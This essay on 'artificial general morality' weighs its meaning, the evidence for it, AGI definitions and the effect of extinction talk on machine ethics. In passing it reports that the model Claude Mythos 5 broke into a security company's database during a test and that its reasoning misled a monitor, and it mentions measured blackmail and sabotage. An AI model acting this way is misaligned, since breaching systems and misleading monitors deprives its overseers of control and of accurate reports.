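Nearly all the evidence about machine morality comes from language models, and many people would deny that any of them is an AGI. Someone could therefore object that artificial general morality is an empty topic, and that philosophers should wait until there is an AGI to examine. This objection conflates three claims: that the phrase has no clear meaning without AGI, that there can't be any evidence about it yet, and that nobody needs to think about it yet. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Astronomers in 1900, for instance, knew what a planet orbiting another star would be, although they had no good evidence of one and no practical use for the concept.

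### Meaning

The term "artificial general morality" is modeled on "artificial general intelligence", but its definition doesn't mention AGI. Someone who had never heard of AGI could understand what it means for a machine to judge and act morally in almost any situation.

According to the dependence argument, a machine with artificial general morality would need a large part of general intelligence. Even if that is correct, this requirement is not part of what "artificial general morality" means. Similarly, every runner needs a heart, but people knew what running was long before William Harvey showed that the heart pumps blood around the body.

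Philosophers often define hypothetical beings. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no personal stake and no favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise like a normal human. No such being exists, but philosophers have still argued about it. Richard Brandt, for example, objected that two ideal observers might react differently to the same act.

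A definition of this kind can rule out candidates. Someone who favours their own country is not an ideal observer, and a program that handles only medical ethics does not have general morality. It also lets people check whether the idea makes sense, since a definition can describe something impossible, such as the largest prime number. Stenseke's work on the complexity of ethics tests the idea of a perfect moral machine in this way.

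But no definition can show that engineers could build such a machine, or what it would decide. Firth's observer, for example, would know whether the old man on the ward understands what he is refusing, but we can't tell from the definition whether the observer would approve of leaving him alone.

An ideal observer can serve as a standard without existing, like a perfectly straight line in geometry. But engineers might build a general-purpose moral agent and hospitals might buy it, so somebody eventually has to decide how many situations count as "almost any" and how good the agent must be. The arrival of AGI wouldn't settle that, because people would still have to decide what they want from a moral machine.

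In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) doubts that some ideals of this kind are intelligible. Discussing plans to enhance humans with technology, he argues that there is no vantage point from which to judge whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and that, for all anyone knows, a crowd of them would start hitting one another. This worry has some force against the idea of a machine morally superior to every human, but much less against a machine that handles most situations about as well as decent people do, because people already have plenty of practice judging one another's conduct.

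### Evidence

Some claims about general morality can be tested before AGI exists. A claim that something never happens can be refuted by a single case, and OpenAI's training on health conversations refuted the view that good conduct never spreads from one domain to another. Claims about how any AGI would behave are much harder to support with experiments on weaker machines, because a more capable machine may also be better at recognising tests or finding excuses.

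Stenseke sees a circular problem in debates about whether moral machines are desirable. People reasonably want to know why they should build such machines before they start, but it is unclear what the machines would be like until someone builds a few. He therefore considers building them a necessary step in finding out whether they are desirable.

Some evidence suggests that people's opinions do change in this way. Stenseke cites a large study by Bigman and Gray, in which participants disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the outcomes were good. But participants in such a study have to imagine most of what the machine is like. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the preference for a human adviser over GPT-4 was much weaker among people who had read the advice.

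Stenseke proposes that the morality philosophers ask of a machine should depend partly on what engineers can give it, and that engineers who can build a machine still have to ask whether they should. He warns that ethicists working alone may criticise a machine that exists only in their imagination, and in the worst case persuade governments to ban something for no good reason. They may also argue that a machine can't be moral because it lacks some quality that nobody knows how to express in computational terms. Such an argument could be correct, but an engineer can't do much with it.

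Engineers are tempted to pick whichever morality is easiest to program. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, 28 of 50 systems used an ethics of duties, an ethics of consequences, or both. Stenseke doesn't think this is a coincidence, because duties look like the "if X, do Y" statements of ordinary software, and good consequences look like the scores that learning programs maximise. To reduce confusion, he suggests researchers state whether the machine they are discussing is feasible with current technology or only possible in the long run.

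The circularity is only partial, because people can judge some machines from a description without building them. Stenseke agrees that some inventions are so dangerous that the idea alone is reason enough not to build them, and he doesn't exempt any project from needing a justification. Without these limits, his argument would allow people to build anything to find out whether it was a good idea.

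Moor advised researchers to concentrate for now on building limited explicit ethical agents, which could prevent some harm even though they would fall short of full ethical agents. This is a cautious way to begin, and researchers can learn something from it without waiting for AGI or settling whether a machine could be conscious.

They may not learn much about breadth, though, because MedEthEx could never have shown whether moral learning spreads from medicine to hiring. Experiments on language models can show this kind of spread, so these models provide much better evidence about general morality, even though they did not come out of machine ethics.

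### Practical importance

Even if artificial general morality makes sense as a topic and there is some evidence about it, this could be the wrong time to work on it. Nordmann's main complaint about the ethics of new technology is that people reason in an "if-and-then" pattern. They start with something that might happen, forget the "if", and conclude that a consequence demands attention now. For example, it is fair to ask whether withholding a cure for ageing would be murder if medicine ever found one. But some enthusiasts go on to accuse anyone who questions such research today of being complicit in murder.

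An argument about moral machines could easily have the same flaw. Someone might argue that if a machine had general morality, it would be wrong to keep it out of hospitals, where it could prevent cruel mistakes, and conclude that hospitals should start handing over their ethical decisions. That conclusion requires a machine that exists and works, but the premise is only about a hypothetical one.

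Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. Ethicists worried about machines that might one day read thoughts, but paid much less attention to doctors who were already changing patients' moods with electrodes in the brain. Nordmann prefers the way people approached global warming, where they first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

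One of Nordmann's targets is a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. The objection is logically right, since many silly possibilities can't be ruled out either. But Bostrom's possibility did deserve attention. Twenty years later, people are arguing about whether AGI has already arrived, and anyone who had dismissed the subject as incredible would have had to catch up quickly.

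The best defence of early speculation is that nobody can tell which possibilities deserve attention without first thinking about them. Suppose an event has probability *p* and would do an amount of harm *H*, and early work would prevent a fraction *r* of that harm. The work is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and early work would prevent a tenth of the harm, the work is worth funding when the harm is more than a thousand times the cost of the work. People insure their houses against fire for a similar reason, although most houses never burn down.

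The formula also shows how speculation can go wrong. People can easily imagine an enormous *H*, but *r* may be close to zero if the future machine is so unlike present ones that nothing learned now would apply to it. Speculation is most useful when the imagined machine shares important features with machines people can already study.

Researchers choose their goals long before they reach them, so a debate that begins only once AGI exists can't influence whether anyone builds it. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, make a related point about research on subjects such as human enhancement. They warn that holding all bioethics to the same standard of practical impact may wrongly restrict speculative work.

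Nordmann does not object to imaginary cases as such. Philosophers can learn from a scenario without believing it. The story of the care robot that moves to a personnel office is useful in this way because it helps show what fair hiring requires of anyone, robot or human, even if no hospital ever owns such a robot.

General morality is less vulnerable to Nordmann's criticism than immortality is, because the need for general morality doesn't depend on AGI. Nordmann wants ethics to start from present capabilities and problems, and the moral breadth of general-purpose assistants is a present problem. The criticism applies better to debates about which new moral truths a superintelligence would discover.

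### Whether AGI already exists

Some people believe that AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A month later, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year, he had listed continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve.

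All three know what the leading models can do, so they probably disagree at least partly about what "AGI" means. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it appeared only in technical papers.

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems on both performance and breadth. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains, a "Competent" AGI must match the median skilled adult at most tasks. The higher grades require it to reach the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally to outperform everyone. Systems from about 2024 reached only the lowest grade, "Emerging". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "Competent" fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

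The best models of late 2026 have a much stronger claim to that grade. Whether they have reached it depends on which tasks count and which people they are compared with. For example, the median radiologist can interpret X-rays that the median adult can't.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 per cent. Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would surely score higher, but any model that still gets zero for memory storage can't score above 90 per cent.

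*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an ordinary average of the ten scores, because excellence in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. If one multiplied the scores together and took the tenth root instead, GPT-5 would get zero. The choice of average greatly affects how close a machine seems to be to AGI, but not whether it has reached it, since both methods give 100 per cent only for full marks in every ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows on from Google DeepMind's scale, objects instead that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

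In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego set a lower standard and argued that language models had already met it. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they don't think general intelligence has to be perfect, master every task or work like a human mind, since no individual human can do everything either. Their lowest tier of evidence includes ordinary conversation, and the next includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving. They don't require the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few humans reach it.

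*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replies that this changes the subject. It argues that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, which high benchmark scores don't establish. It cites a study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but remained confident when people held back because the evidence was thin.

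Almost all of their evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and Astra's results weaken the part about unfamiliar conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives a system puzzles it has never seen, without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Which score is fairer depends on whether the software that preserved its reasoning counts as part of the system. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed, on average, 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people. It also reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

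Depending on the definition, a model could count as AGI or not if it beats the median skilled adult at 90% of cognitive tasks, including new puzzles, but can't retain anything it learns from one day to the next.

| Standard | Is the imagined model an AGI? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "Competent" grade | Probably yes, because it does well at most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because it gets nothing for storing memories |
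| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Probably yes, because humans have gaps too |
| Marcus and co-authors | Probably not, if its forgetting makes it unreliable |

Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites older expert forecasts whose median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about what machines can do will end the dispute, because the definitions also differ on which achievements are valuable. That seems right for a machine with uneven abilities, though there would be much less to argue about if a machine passed every proposed test.

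For general morality, a machine's particular abilities matter more than whether it counts as an AGI. The ward robot needs to know that the old man also refused his tablets yesterday, so a poor memory is a moral handicap, although written notes would help. A moral agent also needs common sense and the ability to work out what other people think. All three abilities are on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but so are keeping a musical beat and moving a pointer quickly, which a moral agent could usually do without. The list has no entry for moral judgement, so a machine could score 100 per cent and still treat people terribly.

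If Chen and his co-authors are right, tests of recent language models are already tests of AGI. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database in one of them, which would show that an AGI may not reliably act morally. If Marcus is right, the incident shows only what can go wrong with a powerful system that isn't generally intelligent. Either way, developers have the same fault to correct.

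*Meta-ethics and AI* holds that AGI includes moral reasoning by definition. If so, people can't wait for AGI before discussing machine morality, because they need a standard of moral reasoning for machines to tell whether AGI has arrived.

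## How talk of AGI shapes the debate about moral machines

People can discuss moral machines before AGI exists, but the prospect of AGI affects which questions they ask. If they imagine a machine that could wipe out humanity, they will want to know whether anyone can stop it, whereas a care robot raises the question of what it should do when an old man refuses his pills.

### Academic writing on the ethics of AGI

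A 2021 discourse analysis gives fairly direct evidence of what academics discuss when they write about AGI and ethics. In May 2019 its author searched an engineering and physical sciences database and a philosophy database for work on ethics that used the term "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence". The search found 81 relevant articles and books, 38 from the technical database, 39 from the philosophical one and 4 from both. The author labelled the passages about ethics and grouped the labels into themes, without choosing the themes in advance.

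The technical writers and the philosophers both treated the ethics of AGI as mainly about existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. Both wanted to prevent the worst outcomes before pursuing the benefits. The technical writers were more willing than the philosophers to trust experts to govern AGI, while the philosophers put more trust in the public. The technical writers were also keener on the idea that an AGI could discover moral facts. The philosophers worried that if there are no such facts, an AGI might announce some anyway and people might be forced to live by them.

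These concerns affect what people ask of a moral machine. In 2014 Kornai, one of the technical writers, wanted only guidelines "strong enough to stave off existential threat", not a complete ethics for every circumstance. A machine with such guidelines might never endanger humanity and still be unable to decide what to do about the nurse who reports expired drugs. A higher standard, that a machine discover moral facts, would require far more than a decent person can do. Artificial general morality lies between these two standards and seems to have received less attention than either, although the author reported only the seven debates that seemed most significant.

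The search probably explains part of the result. Anyone who looks up "superintelligence" will find a lot of writing about machines that far exceed humans, and will miss a paper on care robots that never mentions AGI. The two groups also overlap, because the analysis sorted works by database. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, appears in both. The analysis leaves out blogs and company documents, where much of the debate takes place, and all the works it covers predate ChatGPT. It shows that academics who wrote about AGI usually had extinction in mind, but it doesn't show that the idea of AGI led anyone to neglect other questions.

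### Narrow systems and AGI as separate subjects

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish clearly between present systems and AGI. They begin with a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software has no information about race, yet it rejects black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. Perhaps it penalises people who have lived in very poor areas. If the software is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why.

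Bostrom and Yudkowsky think software that takes over an official's work should meet the standards people set for officials. Its decisions should be transparent and predictable, it should resist manipulation, and someone should answer for its mistakes. None of these standards requires the software to understand fairness.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss AGI in a separate section, as "a qualitatively different class of problem". A toaster is designed for bread, and it may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it. An AGI will constantly meet situations its designers didn't foresee. They can't list the right action for each one, so they have to describe good behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring that the machine's actions don't harm humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict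 its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to win. To check that an AGI is safe, engineers would have to verify what it is trying to do, and they would also have to build ethical thinking.

So in this essay narrow systems have to meet social standards, and only AGI has to think about ethics. A general-purpose assistant that falls short of AGI has to do both. Suppose the bank replaces its mortgage software with such an assistant, and an applicant explains that she missed several payments because her violent husband controlled their account at the time. A sensible person would hold the missed payments against her less, even if the bank's rules don't mention such cases. But applicants also need to know in advance how the bank will treat them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar point about courts, which follow precedent so that people can plan their lives. They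 ask for predictability from narrow systems and accept losing some of it with AGI. This leaves open how much predictability to give up for an assistant that also needs judgement.

People who think only about programs that need no morality and machines that rival humans will overlook several other questions that are central to artificial general morality. The bank needs to know how much moral competence the assistant's job requires, and whether what the assistant learned about fairness in lending will carry over to customers' complaints. It also has to decide who is responsible for a judgement in a case that nobody at the bank foresaw.

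The division was reasonable when Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it, because very few systems fell between Deep Blue and an imagined AGI. They also recognised that even Deep Blue differs from the toaster in that its programmers couldn't plan each move.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that talk of powerful future machines does more damage than just leaving a gap. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from the British House of Lords, and adds that the extinction debate reflects the fears of wealthy countries and can ignore people who are suffering elsewhere. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested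 that extinction gets so much attention because writers such as Bostrom illustrate it with wonderful stories, which make it easy to talk about. The greatest risk, the expert said, may be something else.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the claim that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. It examines whether each supposed effect of the talk occurs, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from those harms. For example, critics blame the talk for hype and investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

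Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were in the United States, and 1,500 were in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then judged how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead judged how likely the outcomes are within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions.

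The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on ratings of present harms was mixed:

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
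| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. The fall in perceived impact only just missed that threshold, so it should not be dismissed, but it disappeared in the larger third experiment. All the other changes were increases, though only one was significant. Whichever headlines they had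 read, participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that extinction talk doesn't distract from present harms. Hoes is a little more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

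Critics can reply that they were mainly worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. This reply seems right. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all of them to both mortgage software and biological weapons. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. But fear of extinction could lead governments to hire more inspectors, and the experiments don't measure that either.

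People who want action on the risk of extinction from AI may have their own reason to discuss nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

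Neither side of this dispute is mainly about moral competence in machines. People can largely study bias, misinformation and job losses without asking whether a machine has any moral understanding. The same is true of extinction if the only aim is to keep the machine under control. People can hold both worries at once, but that doesn't mean either leaves much room for asking whether a machine judges well.

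### Lazar's complaint

Lazar complains that moral competence gets too little attention both from security researchers, who rely on external controls such as filters, and from people focused on extinction. He answers the first group that filters need moral judgement too, and the second that avoiding catastrophe can involve hard moral choices.

Both answers rely on Lazar's broad definition of alignment, under which an agent is aligned if it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. Alignment defined this way clearly requires competence with reasons, but someone who wants only to prevent a few disasters can reject the definition. Lazar also admits that his group has mostly studied analytical competence, while alignment depends much more on practical competence. People who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy, so he calls his research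 a bet that might fail.

The example of Anthropic's monitor partly supports Lazar. The monitor is an external control, and it would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems. Better values alone wouldn't have helped, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor about the facts. But moral judgement depends on getting such facts right, so an external control needs some of the same general understanding as the machine it monitors.

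Controls on a model also govern the people who use it. Lazar expects AI agents to enforce rules more and more often, sometimes acting as police, judge and jury. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 briefly came with restrictions on its use for cybersecurity and biology research, and Lazar thinks some of the resulting complaints illustrate what happens when a system enforces rules without enough judgement. A security researcher could argue, perhaps rightly, that preventing an epidemic justifies frustrating a few biologists, but deciding how many legitimate requests to refuse is still a moral decision.

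One of Lazar's arguments concerns disempowerment, in which people gradually lose control of their lives or society to machines without anyone being killed. Suppose a trainee lawyer asks an assistant to draft every letter. The letters are good, but after two years the trainee still can't write one. A filter against dangerous content wouldn't flag the letters, because each one is harmless. To prevent this on a large scale, an assistant has to judge when to do the work and when to help someone learn to do it. Lazar thinks this requires more moral skill than most humans have.

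His complaint fits the academic writing of 2019 better than the work of the leading companies in 2026. Anthropic has trained models to give ethical advice, and OpenAI has rewarded truthfulness and concern for others, so some people who worry about safety do take moral competence seriously. Still, Anthropic's researchers mainly measured misconduct such as blackmail and sabotage, which are much easier to count than cases where a model helps a trainee too much.

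### Benefits and costs of imagining AGI

Talk of AGI has helped people think about generality early. MedEthEx dealt with one dilemma, so its designers did not need to ask how a machine would behave in thousands of unfamiliar situations. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked because they were thinking about AGI. Developers of general-purpose assistants now face the same question, whether or not their products count as AGI.

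There is also some experimental evidence that imagined futures help people to foresee harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who named possible harms without a story, people who had a speculative story, and people who also discussed the story interactively. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy,

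H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. H is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.329 without a story, 2.927 with one and 3.701 with a story and discussion. Since 2ᴴ gives the number of types in an evenly spread set with the same entropy, this is like going from 5 equally common types of harm to about 8 and then 13. Without a story, 79 per cent of the answers concerned health, loss of services or privacy. Cultural and political harms came up only among people who had discussed a story.

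More variety doesn't guarantee that people find the harms that matter most. The stories were also about healthcare AI, which already exists in some form, so the result supports imagining unfamiliar situations more than imagining superintelligence.

Talk of AGI has drawbacks mostly when people imagine a finished agent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky move from AGI to the moral status of possibly conscious machines, and then to machines more intelligent than humans. These are legitimate subjects, but a hospital choosing a care robot needs to know about much less complete machines. Nordmann's complaint that speculation uses up scarce ethical concern applies here if researchers neglect those machines.

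Christian Herzog, in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, gives two examples of what they might miss. One is a "moral replica", software that makes decisions by copying one person's moral views. A chief executive could use replicas to run every branch of a company. Human managers sometimes object to orders or have other concerns, such as the environment, but a replica would agree with the chief executive every time. The other is a "moral calculator", which helps people think through ethical problems. An early version would understand only part of morality, and busy people would be tempted to accept its answers without checking them, so their own moral thinking might narrow to what the calculator covers.

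Herzog thinks market pressure makes both outcomes likely, because companies will pay for faster decisions long before anyone builds a machine that improves human morality. Herzog acknowledges that this argument is speculative. But replicas and calculators don't require AGI, and people who think only about whether a perfected moral machine would be good for humanity could easily overlook them.

People may also lose sight of who is responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may exaggerate how independent their AI systems are, which hides the human decisions behind them. If the ward robot lets the old man miss an important dose, the hospital might say that the robot decided to respect his wishes, even though people chose the robot, wrote its instructions and decided how many nurses would be on duty that night. A full ethical agent might share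 the blame with them, but the robot can't if moral responsibility requires mental states it doesn't have.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw this danger in narrow systems. Officials already avoid blame by pointing to established procedures, and an apparently impartial machine could be an even better excuse. Letting a human overrule the machine may not help, because an official who overrules it and is wrong will be blamed personally, so doing nothing is safer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would avoid some of this confusion by calling machines safe instead of moral. But changing the name wouldn't change the official's incentive, so a hospital or bank also has to make someone answerable for accepting the machine's decisions.

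### "Super Intelligence" in the US government

The vocabulary of this debate entered US government policy on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports. The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and growing capabilities, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The newspaper describes the aim as improving AI's poor public image.

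According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, and it places no obligations on private companies. The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The biased mortgage software therefore counts as Super Intelligence, and MedEthEx probably does too.

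Bostrom and most other writers use the word "superintelligence" only for machines that far exceed humans. His suggestion that such a machine could surpass people in moral thinking is at least worth debating. Nobody should apply that suggestion to mortgage software, but an applicant who reads that a federal agency used Super Intelligence to assess a loan may think the decision was wiser than a human's. The name "Super Intelligence" also draws attention away from the people who set the system's objectives, although the legal definition mentions them.

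Both meanings are already in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that describes a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a leading language model that has reached superintelligence or is close to it. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which would also cover the mortgage software if it used the order's definition.

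The order could eventually lead to changes in the law as well as in names. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems, and to consider whether it should replace the old one. Only Congress can replace the old definition. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products are subject to laws that depend on it. If Congress adopted one that covered only the most capable systems, a bank's mortgage software could fall outside laws that apply to it now.
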